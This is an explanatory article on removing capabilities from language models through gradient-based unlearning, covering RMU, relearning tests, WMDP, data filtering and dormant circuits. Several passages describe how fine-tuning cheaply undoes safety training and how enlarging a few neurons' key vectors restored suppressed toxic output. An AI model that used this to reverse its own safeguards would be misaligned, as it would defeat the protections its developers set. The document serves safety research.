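# Removing capabilities from neural networks by modifying gradients

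## What it means to remove a capability by changing gradients

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained neural network so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen capability and keeps the rest. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) recounts how, from about 2016, researchers looked for ways to honour the European Union's "right to be forgotten" when a model had already been trained on one person's data along with everyone else's. With large language models, the aim widened to include copyright and safety. For example, a developer might want a model that can tutor a biology student but cannot help anyone enhance a pathogen.

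Most unlearning methods that change a model's weights use the same optimization process that trained it, so the explanation starts with training.

### Loss, gradients and the transformer

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a single number called the loss measures the mismatch between the network's output and the desired output. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

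The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, and a number called the learning rate sets the size of the step.

Backpropagation computes all the slopes at once. A forward pass computes the output and stores the intermediate values, called activations. A backward pass then starts at the loss and applies the chain rule one layer at a time, using the gradient at each layer's output to compute the gradient at its input, which is also the output of the layer before. The gradient therefore passes through the same connections as the activations, in reverse, and a programmer can alter it at any point along the way.

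Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the term "residual stream" for the vector that the blocks update. Each attention layer and MLP takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A final matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

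Modules add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so a module's output can affect the prediction directly or through later modules that take it as input. The gradient flows back along both kinds of path.

### Forget set, retain set and the basic update

Unlearning needs a forget set, which holds examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds examples of what it should keep. *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022) gives the strict version of the problem, in which the forget set is part of the training data and the retain set is the rest. Unlearning is then exact if it produces the same distribution of models as training from scratch on the retain set alone.

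That definition suits a deletion request but fits a capability less well, because nobody has a list of every document from which a model learned virology. In practice the forget set is a sample of text that exercises the capability. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), for instance, used 567 short texts paraphrasing hazardous biology facts as the forget set and 1,000 passages of web text from the same field as the retain set. The facts came from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

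*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the retain set should represent every fact outside the target, and so it effectively determines where the target ends. A method may remove too little, so that the targeted fact resurfaces when someone rephrases the question, or too much, so that the model also loses unrelated knowledge.

The simplest way to forget is to run training backwards. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed just this: negate the ordinary loss on the text in question, so that each step makes the text less probable. The method is known as gradient ascent, because it climbs the loss that training had descended. Gradient difference adds ordinary descent on the retain set. If $L$ is the ordinary loss, $D_f$ the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set, the combined loss is

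$$-L(D_f) + \lambda L(D_r)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark in which models learn about 200 invented authors and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of them, has this formula with $\lambda = 1$. One step on the weights $\theta$ with learning rate $\eta$ is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(g_u + \lambda g_r)$$

Here $g_u$, the unlearning gradient, is the gradient of $-L(D_f)$, and $g_r$, the retain gradient, is the gradient of $L(D_r)$. Other methods use a different unlearning loss, or a retain term that penalises any drift from the original model's predictions, but they keep the two-part structure. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) still gives this two-part objective as the standard one in practice.

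A well-understood flaw of gradient ascent is that it pushes hardest on what the model has already forgotten. The slope of $\log p$ is the slope of $p$ divided by $p$, so the slope of $p$ is multiplied by 2 when a token's probability is one half, and by 1,000 when it is one in a thousand. The loss that gradient ascent increases also has no upper bound. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on other data, using Llama-2-7B and the *TOFU* data. They took the dot product of the unlearning gradient with the gradient of the ordinary loss on other data. A negative value means that an unlearning step makes the model worse on that data. Under gradient ascent the values became strongly negative, and the damage on other data closely tracked the forgetting in size and timing. Multiplying each token's term by a power of its probability reduced the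 harm considerably.

This kind of damage to abilities the developer wants to keep is called disruption. In gradient difference, the retain term has to repair the damage while the unlearning term keeps causing it. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, consider this inefficient because pre-training has tuned the weights so finely that they are easy to break and slow to repair. They instead alter the unlearning gradient so that it does less damage in the first place.

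### The update as an outer product

A single weight matrix $W$ inside an MLP receives an activation vector $a$ and produces $z = Wa$. Backpropagation computes the module output gradient $g$, which contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each coordinate of $z$, before any weight update is computed.

The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ can affect the loss only through $z_i$, and it affects $z_i$ in proportion to $a_j$. Its slope is therefore $g_i a_j$. Doing this for every weight gives the whole matrix of slopes as an outer product, a column vector times a row vector:

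$$\nabla_W L = g\,a^\top$$

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) contains the short chain-rule proof. A small example shows what follows from it. Let $W$ be the two-by-two identity matrix, let the activation on a forget example be $a = (2, 1)$, and suppose the unlearning loss sends back $g = (0.5, -1)$. Then

$$g\,a^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

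A step of descent on the unlearning loss with learning rate 0.1 gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.05 \\ 0.2 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output for the forget example moves from $(2, 1)$ to $(1.75, 1.5)$, as intended. But the output for an example the developer wanted to keep, with activation $(1, 2)$, also moves, from $(1, 2)$ to $(0.8, 2.4)$. This shift is in the same direction and 80 percent as large. The output for an activation of $(1, -2)$, which is at right angles to $a$, does not change. The collateral damage in this one matrix depends on how much the other activations overlap with $a$.

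Something similar happens in real models. Suppose the target is "The capital of France is Paris". "Paris" can become less likely because the model loses the fact, but also because it loses the meaning of "capital" or the tendency to put a noun after "is". *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* reports that when a model unlearned this fact, it also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75 percent as strongly.

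A real update sums the outer products over all tokens in a batch, $\sum_t g_t a_t^\top$, where $a_t$ is the activation and $g_t$ is the module output gradient for token $t$. A method can modify each token's two vectors before multiplying them or modify the summed matrix afterwards, and this choice greatly affects what it can filter out.

### Suppression and removal

Removing a capability takes away what the model needs to perform it, while suppressing a capability only stops it from showing in outputs. For example, training a model to reply "I don't know" suppresses an answer that the model may still be able to give. Gradient ascent is meant to remove the capability. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning methods by whether they are meant to remove or suppress, and reviews a growing body of findings that many removal methods behave like suppression in practice. Outputs alone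 cannot show which has happened, so researchers also fine-tune the model after unlearning and watch how quickly the capability returns.

Bogen and colleagues use "removal" more narrowly, to mean taking the influence of specific training data out of the weights. They argue that nobody can find and delete a record in the weights as they could in a database. The dependable way to remove data is to train a new model without it. Even that doesn't guarantee how the model will behave, because models generalise, and one that never saw a picture of Spiderman might still draw something very like him. Similarly, a model trained without the forget data is a good yardstick for the removal of hazardous capabilities, but it could conceivably work out some of the missing material from ordinary chemistry.

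Suppression may be enough for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can screen requests and outputs and patch failures after noticing them. The developer can't do this for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that fine-tuning can often undo post-training protections cheaply and that users can often remove safety classifiers. The developer also can't recall the weights once they are public.

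The knowledge at issue is hard to leave out of a model because it is dual-use. The same biology serves vaccine research and weapons, and the same understanding of software flaws serves defenders and intruders. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models lag the leading closed ones by less than a year. Developers have begun to test what a malicious user could do with such models. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes how the company fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. If the capability were actually gone from the weights, a malicious user would have to teach it to the model again, with whatever data and computing that required.

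### Facts, skills and tendencies

The difficulty of removal depends on what is being removed. A fact is a narrow association, such as a country's capital or the name of a virus strain, and it can be stated in a few sentences. Three paraphrases per fact make a usable forget set.

A skill is the ability to carry out an open-ended range of tasks, like finding and exploiting a flaw in unfamiliar software. That skill depends on many facts and procedures, most of which honest programmers also need. Bogen and colleagues doubt that there is an obvious way to translate a target like "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" into something an algorithm can act on, because the model assembles such a concept from patterns spread across its training data. A forget set can include only a sample of the tasks a skill covers, so a model that fails every question in the set may still have much of the skill.

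A tendency is a disposition to behave in a certain way, such as flattering users or making threats. A model can lose a tendency without losing any information. Sondej and colleagues tried to isolate tendencies by pairing each forget example with a harmless counterpart that shares its prompt or context, so that the two differ only in the behaviour.

Whether it makes sense to speak of "removing" a tendency is disputed. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* argues that developers should remove bad dispositions before reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour and so can only strengthen what the model already sometimes does. A commenter on the post objected that a disposition is a matter of behaviour, not of information in the weights, and asked why ordinary training against it would not be enough. The reply was that later modifications tend to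 break trained refusals, and that a realistic goal is to withstand low-effort attempts to restore the behaviour, not every possible attempt. That seems a fair answer, but it implies that a tendency can be "removed" only in the sense of being made hard to bring back, whereas a fact is something definite that the weights either encode or do not.

### Where a gradient can be changed

A developer can intervene at several points between computing the loss and updating the weights. They can weaken or block the gradient along some paths, so that a module's update depends more on its direct contribution to the output and less on what it passes to later modules. They can also freeze most of the network so that the gradient updates only chosen components. For individual weights, a method can compare the unlearning gradient with the retain gradient and discard changes that look harmful to capabilities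 the model should keep. A method can also act before the update is formed, by removing whatever the forget set shares with ordinary text from the activations and module output gradients used to compute it. A developer who controls training from the start can decide which data updates which region of the network, so that a capability is concentrated in one region that the developer can later delete.

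## How removal is tested

Measuring a model's loss on the forget set is the most obvious test of unlearning, but a high loss is limited evidence because a few extremely unlikely tokens can account for most of it, and a model can stop repeating a sentence while still encoding the fact in it. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, cite a case in which rewording the questions raised unlearned models' scores as much as tenfold. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, made small, harmless changes to several popular benchmarks and found that supposedly unlearned information was still accessible. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that many methods fail once a question comes with earlier dialogue or a request to reconsider.

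Even outputs that look perfect are poor evidence that a capability has been removed. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on English and Korean, with Korean as the capability to remove, and an "oracle" of the same design on only the English half. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its output probabilities on both languages almost exactly matched the oracle's, which is the best result an unlearning method that works on outputs could achieve. But when they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. All three behaved alike before the Korean training, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from something left in its weights.

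### The relearning test

The simplest relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model on the forgotten examples and measures how much of the capability returns. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), for instance, has models unlearn a tenth of a dataset, then trains them on a random tenth of what they unlearned. It scores them by extraction strength, which is high when a model can produce the rest of an answer from its first few words.

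The trouble with this version is that training on a fact also teaches it. A model that never knew the fact would improve too, so the tester needs a comparison model trained without the forget set. Dorna and colleagues compare the two with a ratio:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{retain}}}{\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}},\ 1\right)$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{retain}}$ is the comparison model's rise in score during relearning, and $\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}$ is the unlearned model's rise under the same training. If the comparison model gains 5 points and the unlearned model gains 20, $R$ is 0.25, and the unlearned model is evidently recovering something it already had. An $R$ of 1 means the unlearned model learns no faster than a model that never saw the data. The test works well for TOFU's invented authors, because the comparison model needs only a short fine-tuning run. For knowledge acquired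 in pre-training, the comparison model would need its own pre-training run.

Another way to test removal is to unlearn a set of facts from one domain, split the set at random, retrain the model on one part and ask it about the other. Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 cannot teach a model when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, so if the model recovers the second date, that date must still have been in the weights. The tester can also train for as long as they like without giving the answers away. But the test depends on the facts being independent, which is hard to arrange in a field like virology.

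Testers can also try to restore a removed capability by training on text unrelated to the forget set. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) found that training on the forgotten data restored performance fastest, but retained or unrelated data also restored it more slowly. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes recovery from harmless data to syntax, so shared sentence patterns may matter more than a shared topic.

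### WMDP and RMU

Much of this testing uses WMDP, a proxy benchmark for hazardous knowledge introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The first version had 4,157 questions, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 in the public release. Experts wrote questions about precursors to dangerous knowledge, its components and closely related topics, because publishing questions about the dangerous knowledge itself could have helped spread it. A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks what a malicious user would need, but a high score is less informative because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

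Li and colleagues also introduced the method that has become the usual baseline. They first called it CUT, and it is now better known as RMU, for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. RMU corrupts the model's internal representation of forget data instead of its final output. Let $h(x)$ be the activations at a chosen layer for text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ the same activations in the original model. RMU minimises

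$$\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

where $x_f$ is forget text, $x_r$ is retain text, $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets its length and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless vector, which later layers can't use. The second holds the activations for ordinary text where they were.

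RMU lowered WMDP scores and mostly kept general ability. Li and colleagues also tried to read the answers from the activations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers, and failed. But a probe can only find what is present in the activations, so it would fail even if RMU scrambled the activations and left the knowledge in the weights.

### Recovery from separate facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The information is gone if the unlearned weights would have been no different, apart from the randomness of training, had the true answer been the other one. If $\theta$ stands for the trained weights, $U$ for the unlearning process and $Y$ for the answer, this means

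$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they estimated it with a relearning test on separate facts. They called the training facts $T$ and the test facts $V$, and the procedure "retraining on T".

They used four sets of facts:

- the years of major twentieth-century events;
- questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, grouped into categories with little in common;
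- a pruned version of WMDP;
- random birth years for made-up names, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

The pruning removed skill-based questions and near-duplicates, leaving 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Each run used 628 questions as $T$ and 157 as $V$.

Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on random incorrect answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and scoring. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on retained material fell by at most 5 percent of its original value. After unlearning, they retrained for up to six passes over $T$ at six learning rates and kept the best result.

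The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on $V$ after the same retraining. For knowledge from pre-training, the rate was at least 88 percent with every method. The high rate is less striking for the method that used incorrect answers, because it had lowered accuracy less to begin with. Gradient difference and RMU, however, had both appeared to work before retraining. The RMU model that Li and colleagues had released also regained most of its lost accuracy.

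When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that retain accuracy fell to 25 percent, the level of guessing among four options, retraining still recovered most of the event dates, so the 5 percent limit is probably not what held the methods back. They also used the birthdays to check whether training on $T$ could teach the model $V$. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent on $V$ after training on $T$. The same check is impossible for the pre-trained facts because Llama already knows them, so their independence depends on how carefully the questions were chosen, though I find it hard to see how one event's date could reveal another's.

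The results were different for the birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but after gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, the recovery rate was below 35 percent, close to what guessing would give. Knowledge from a recent fine-tuning run may be superficial and easy to remove. Deeb and Roger tried only one such dataset, but the result casts some doubt on benchmarks like TOFU, whose facts also come from fine-tuning.

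They also checked that the test can detect knowledge that is certainly still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by updating only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by updating only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining on others brought it back to 83 percent. Failing to recover anything would be less conclusive, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, and retraining on some facts might then not expose the rest. The test also doesn't suit a skill such as coding, which nobody can split into independent facts.

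Sondej and Yang propose that the recovery happens because unlearning damages general concepts that $T$ and $V$ share, and retraining on $T$ repairs them. This fits the result well and implies that the specific facts were never removed.

### Findings since 2024

Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) lists recovery through other facts among the usual robustness tests. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the same split into $T$ and $V$ and still describes current methods as lacking robustness.

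Xu and colleagues sorted forgetting by whether it also ruins retained abilities and whether relearning reverses it. In one experiment, they applied gradient ascent to the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B, with a penalty for drifting on retain data. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 percent to between 66 and 71 percent, depending on the learning rate. Training for one pass over the forget set restored it to about 77 percent. Some of that gain could be new learning, so it is weaker evidence that the knowledge had remained than recovery after training on separate facts would be. After up to 100 removal requests in a row, some models collapsed on everything. Brief fine-tuning reversed some of these collapses, but others were permanent. Permanent forgetting without collateral damage was very rare, and they describe their one example as only "seemingly irreversible".

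Dorna and colleagues tested how reliable 12 metrics of unlearning are. They first measured how well each metric distinguished 30 models that had learned a set of TOFU facts from 30 that had not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then put about 400 unlearned models through stress tests, including relearning. Truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, separated the two groups best at 0.95, but it scored only 0.43 for robustness to relearning. Extraction strength was the best overall, with 0.92 for separating the groups and 0.68 for robustness to relearning.

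In a comparison of eight unlearning methods, RMU scored 0.52, second to SimNPO's 0.53, but RMU lost much more general ability. Combining the scores differently produced a very different ranking. The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model and facts learned during fine-tuning, which may be easier to remove than other facts.

*Spectral Unlearning* suggests some progress on relearning tests. It reports that one method stayed close to the model trained without the forget data throughout relearning, and that RMU rebounded more sharply with ordinary updates than with the paper's matrix-based updates.

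### Data filtering and distillation as yardsticks

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provided comparison models for hazardous knowledge by training 6.9-billion-parameter networks from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, mostly from technical biology, which came to about 8 percent of the pre-training documents.

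On a harder subset of the WMDP biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0 percent and the strictly filtered one 35.4 percent. In a version that scores each answer separately without showing the model the options, they scored 36.3 and 24.4 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent. Filtering barely changed general abilities. Training a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions tested whether the filtered model was just less used to the format. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap remained.

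The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not increase their hazardous knowledge either, whereas it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts internal representations. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that getting good training data would be harder than running more steps.

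Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and found that filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding Circuit Breaking made it harder for the models to use the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The same limit should apply to unlearning, since a model that has lost a fact can still use it when it appears in the prompt.

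Distillation provides a second standard for comparison without labeling the whole training corpus. It trains a "student" model to imitate the output probabilities of a "teacher". Lee and colleagues first unlearned a capability from the teacher, then distilled the teacher into a student that started from random weights, so the capability couldn't survive in old weights. The student relearned the capability much more slowly than the teacher did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

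Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta$ is the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is random noise, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the damage. With $\alpha = 0$ the weights stay the same, and with both at 1 the student starts from random weights. At its strongest setting, the method, called UNDO, matched the robustness of data filtering with 60 to 80 percent of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pre-training data.

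Those figures come from small models trained to forget either Korean or multiplication and division. On WMDP, UNDO slowed relearning in the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88 percent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled for too short a time, on data amounting to 0.015 percent of the original corpus. So for realistic hazardous knowledge, filtering is the better-tested standard for comparison.

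### What distorts a comparison

Unlearning methods look stronger when they are allowed to do more damage. Deeb and Roger allowed a 5 percent fall in retain accuracy. Sondej and Yang stopped their own method when loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 percent, but let the competing methods go to 3 percent because at 0.1 percent those had lowered accuracy by at most one point. They also found that unlearning beyond the first 0.1 percent of disruption is usually reversible, so the larger allowance may not have helped the competing methods much. They attribute Deeb and Roger's result to the 5 percent allowance, but describe it as a limit on loss, which is not interchangeable with the limit on accuracy that Deeb and Roger used.

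General damage can also look like forgetting, because a broken model fails questions about viruses along with questions about everything else. In the TOFU comparison by Dorna and colleagues, gradient difference had the best forgetting score, 0.97, but the worst overall score, because the resulting model's behaviour had moved so far from that of a model never trained on the data. The team excluded from their stress tests any model that had lost more than 20 percent of its general ability.

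The amount of relearning varies widely between tests. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports that its method is stable after training on 15 samples once or 5 samples three times. In both cases the model sees 15 examples, counting repeats, compared with up to 3,768 in Deeb and Roger's test.

| Test | Relearning data | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* | A few samples | 15 samples once, or 5 samples three times |
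| Lee and colleagues, Korean and arithmetic | The forget set | 500 steps |
| Deeb and Roger | Other facts from the same set | 628 questions, up to 6 passes |
| Sondej and Yang | Other facts from the same field | 80 percent of the facts, 100 passes |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Scientific papers on the topic | 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens |

The result of a fine-tuning test can depend on the settings as well as the amount of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method meant to make fine-tuning harder, and recovered full accuracy after searching through many learning rates and training lengths. With only one setting, the test might have made RepNoise look robust.

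Many of WMDP's questions are easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology part. For 32 percent of the questions, three language models all chose the correct answer without seeing the question. On those questions, even a strictly filtered model scored 49 percent, compared with 35 percent on the rest. Training filtered models on deliberately false biology often raised their scores, presumably because it helped them guess.

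Guessing the longest answer can also inflate apparent recovery. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52 percent of the cybersecurity questions on which relearning had raised accuracy, compared with 14 percent of the other questions. Such guessing may also have inflated Deeb and Roger's WMDP result, but not their result for event dates, where the four options are years written in digits and all have the same length.

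Loss is a poor substitute for performance on a task. In "The WHO dates from 1948", only the year depends on knowing the fact, but the loss averages over every token, so it can change a good deal because of words unrelated to that fact. Even a loss aimed at the right token can mislead. When Sondej and Yang lowered a model's score for the answer itself, the model stopped producing the answer but could still pick it out of a list.

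## Direct and indirect paths in the gradient, and fading backpropagation

An unlearned model may fail to produce an answer that its weights still encode. One possible explanation is that part of an early module's gradient comes back through later modules, so an update can make an answer less likely by changing a later module's input without changing that module's weights. Fading backpropagation is meant to weaken that part of the gradient so that updates act on the capability more directly. It did no better than ordinary backpropagation in its inventors' tests, but the idea depends on several facts about transformers that also matter for other methods.

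### Direct, indirect and total effects

The terms come from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, apply them to language models. Let $z$ be one module's output, $m(z)$ the outputs of all the later modules, and $y$ the model's score for some next token. The score depends on $z$ both directly and through the later modules, so it can be written $y(z, m(z))$. If someone replaces $z$ with another value $z'$, there are three effects to measure:

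$$\text{total} = y(z', m(z')) - y(z, m(z))$$
$$\text{direct} = y(z', m(z)) - y(z, m(z))$$
$$\text{indirect} = y(z, m(z')) - y(z, m(z))$$

The total effect of changing $z$ includes the later modules' response. The direct effect is the effect of changing $z$ while holding those modules' outputs at their old values. The indirect effect is the effect of keeping the old $z$ but setting those outputs to what they would have been after the change.

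The direct effect is easy to compute because, apart from a normalisation step, the final score is a linear function of the residual stream. We can therefore multiply the change in the module's output by the final matrix. But a module can directly affect only the prediction at its own token position. In "The capital of France is", the MLP that processes "France" adds its output to the stream for "France", while the prediction "Paris" comes from the stream for "is". Only attention can carry information between the two, so the MLP's direct effect from "France" on "Paris" is zero, even if the model retrieved the fact in that MLP.

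McGrath and colleagues measured these effects in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and recorded the change in the score of the model's preferred token. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it ought to be at least as large because the replacement could also disrupt later layers. After they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs that had been lowering the preferred token's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

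Researchers call this self-repair, and it depends on depth. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, while ablating one of the last layers had only a direct effect because few modules follow it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes overcorrected, so that the model did better without the head. Possibly 30 percent of it came from the final normalisation step, which divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the stream, so the division amplifies what is left.

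### The gradient as a sum over paths

The same split appears in the gradient. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream entering module $i$, and $f_i$ the function the module computes, so that

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + f_i(x_i)$$

The module's Jacobian, $J_i$, is the matrix of slopes that converts a small change in its input into the resulting change in its output. A small change $\delta$ in the stream therefore leaves the module as $\delta + J_i\delta$, or $(I + J_i)\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. If two modules follow, the chain rule gives

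$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_3}(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_3}(I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1)$$

Each of the four terms corresponds to a path. The $I$ term is the path straight along the residual stream and corresponds to the direct effect. The other three go through the first module, the second, or both, and together make up the indirect effect. The direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect for a small change, but may not for a large one.

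Suppose the stream is a single number and the two later modules multiply small changes in their inputs by 2 and 1. The total is $(1 + 2)(1 + 1) = 6$. The direct path contributes 1, the paths through one module contribute 2 and 1, and the path through both contributes 2, so five sixths of the gradient is indirect.

With $n$ later modules, the gradient can take $2^n$ paths, only one of them direct. Veit, Wilber and Belongie introduced this "unraveled view" in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) and measured the paths in an image classifier with 54 residual modules. More than 95 percent of the paths went through 19 to 35 modules. But a path's gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of modules it went through, and paths through more than about 20 modules contributed almost nothing. Ordinary backpropagation therefore already favours short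 paths, at least in that network.

### The dormant-circuit hypothesis

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) suspect that simple unlearning makes harmful circuits dormant, meaning that the circuits remain in the weights but nothing activates them. A circuit here is a group of components that together produce a capability.

The arithmetic of a single MLP neuron shows how this could happen. The neuron has a key vector $k$, which determines when it fires, and a value vector $v$, which it adds to the stream when it does. For an input $x$, its activation is $s = \sigma(k \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function, and it adds $s\,v$ to the stream. If $g$ is the module output gradient, the gradients for the two vectors are

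$$\nabla_v L = s\,g, \qquad \nabla_k L = (g \cdot v)\,\sigma'(k \cdot x)\,x$$

Suppose an update to an earlier module shifts $x$ until $k \cdot x$ is negative. If the activation function is ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input, $s$ and $\sigma'$ are then both zero. The neuron no longer contributes to the answer, so the loss on the forget set has risen, but further unlearning steps on that input can't change $k$ or $v$. Later fine-tuning that shifts $x$ back would reactivate the neuron with its old value vector intact.

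As evidence, Sondej and colleagues cite *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a study of GPT2-medium and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to prefer one over the other. Lee, Bai and colleagues identified 128 value vectors that push the output towards toxic words. They then applied DPO with pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, and an automated toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

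The toxic value vectors had barely changed, but their neurons were less active. Small changes across earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from the inputs that activate those neurons. When Lee, Bai and colleagues multiplied seven of the neurons' key vectors by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model's loss on ordinary text stayed almost the same.

This is good evidence that training can bypass a capability and leave it in place. It is less clear whether unlearning does the same, because DPO penalises drift from the original model and gradient ascent does not. Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect that DPO's penalty is why the changes were so small and widely spread.

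Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, later found that switching off a few toxic neurons explains only part of DPO's effect. They set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their activation levels after DPO, which reproduced 24 percent of the effect in GPT-2 Medium but only 2.5 percent in Gemma-2-2B, with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in between. The rest came from small shifts in activation across all the MLP neurons, about half of which pushed towards toxicity and half away from it. The value vectors were nearly unchanged in these models too, so the capability probably stayed in the weights.

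The claim that inactive neurons receive no gradient is also only approximately true for most language models. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function that gives small negative outputs for negative inputs. An input of −3 gives about −0.004. Lee, Bai and colleagues found that the effect of DPO depended on these small values. Much of the residual stream's shift away from toxicity came from slight changes to the value vectors of earlier neurons that were inactive on the toxic prompts.

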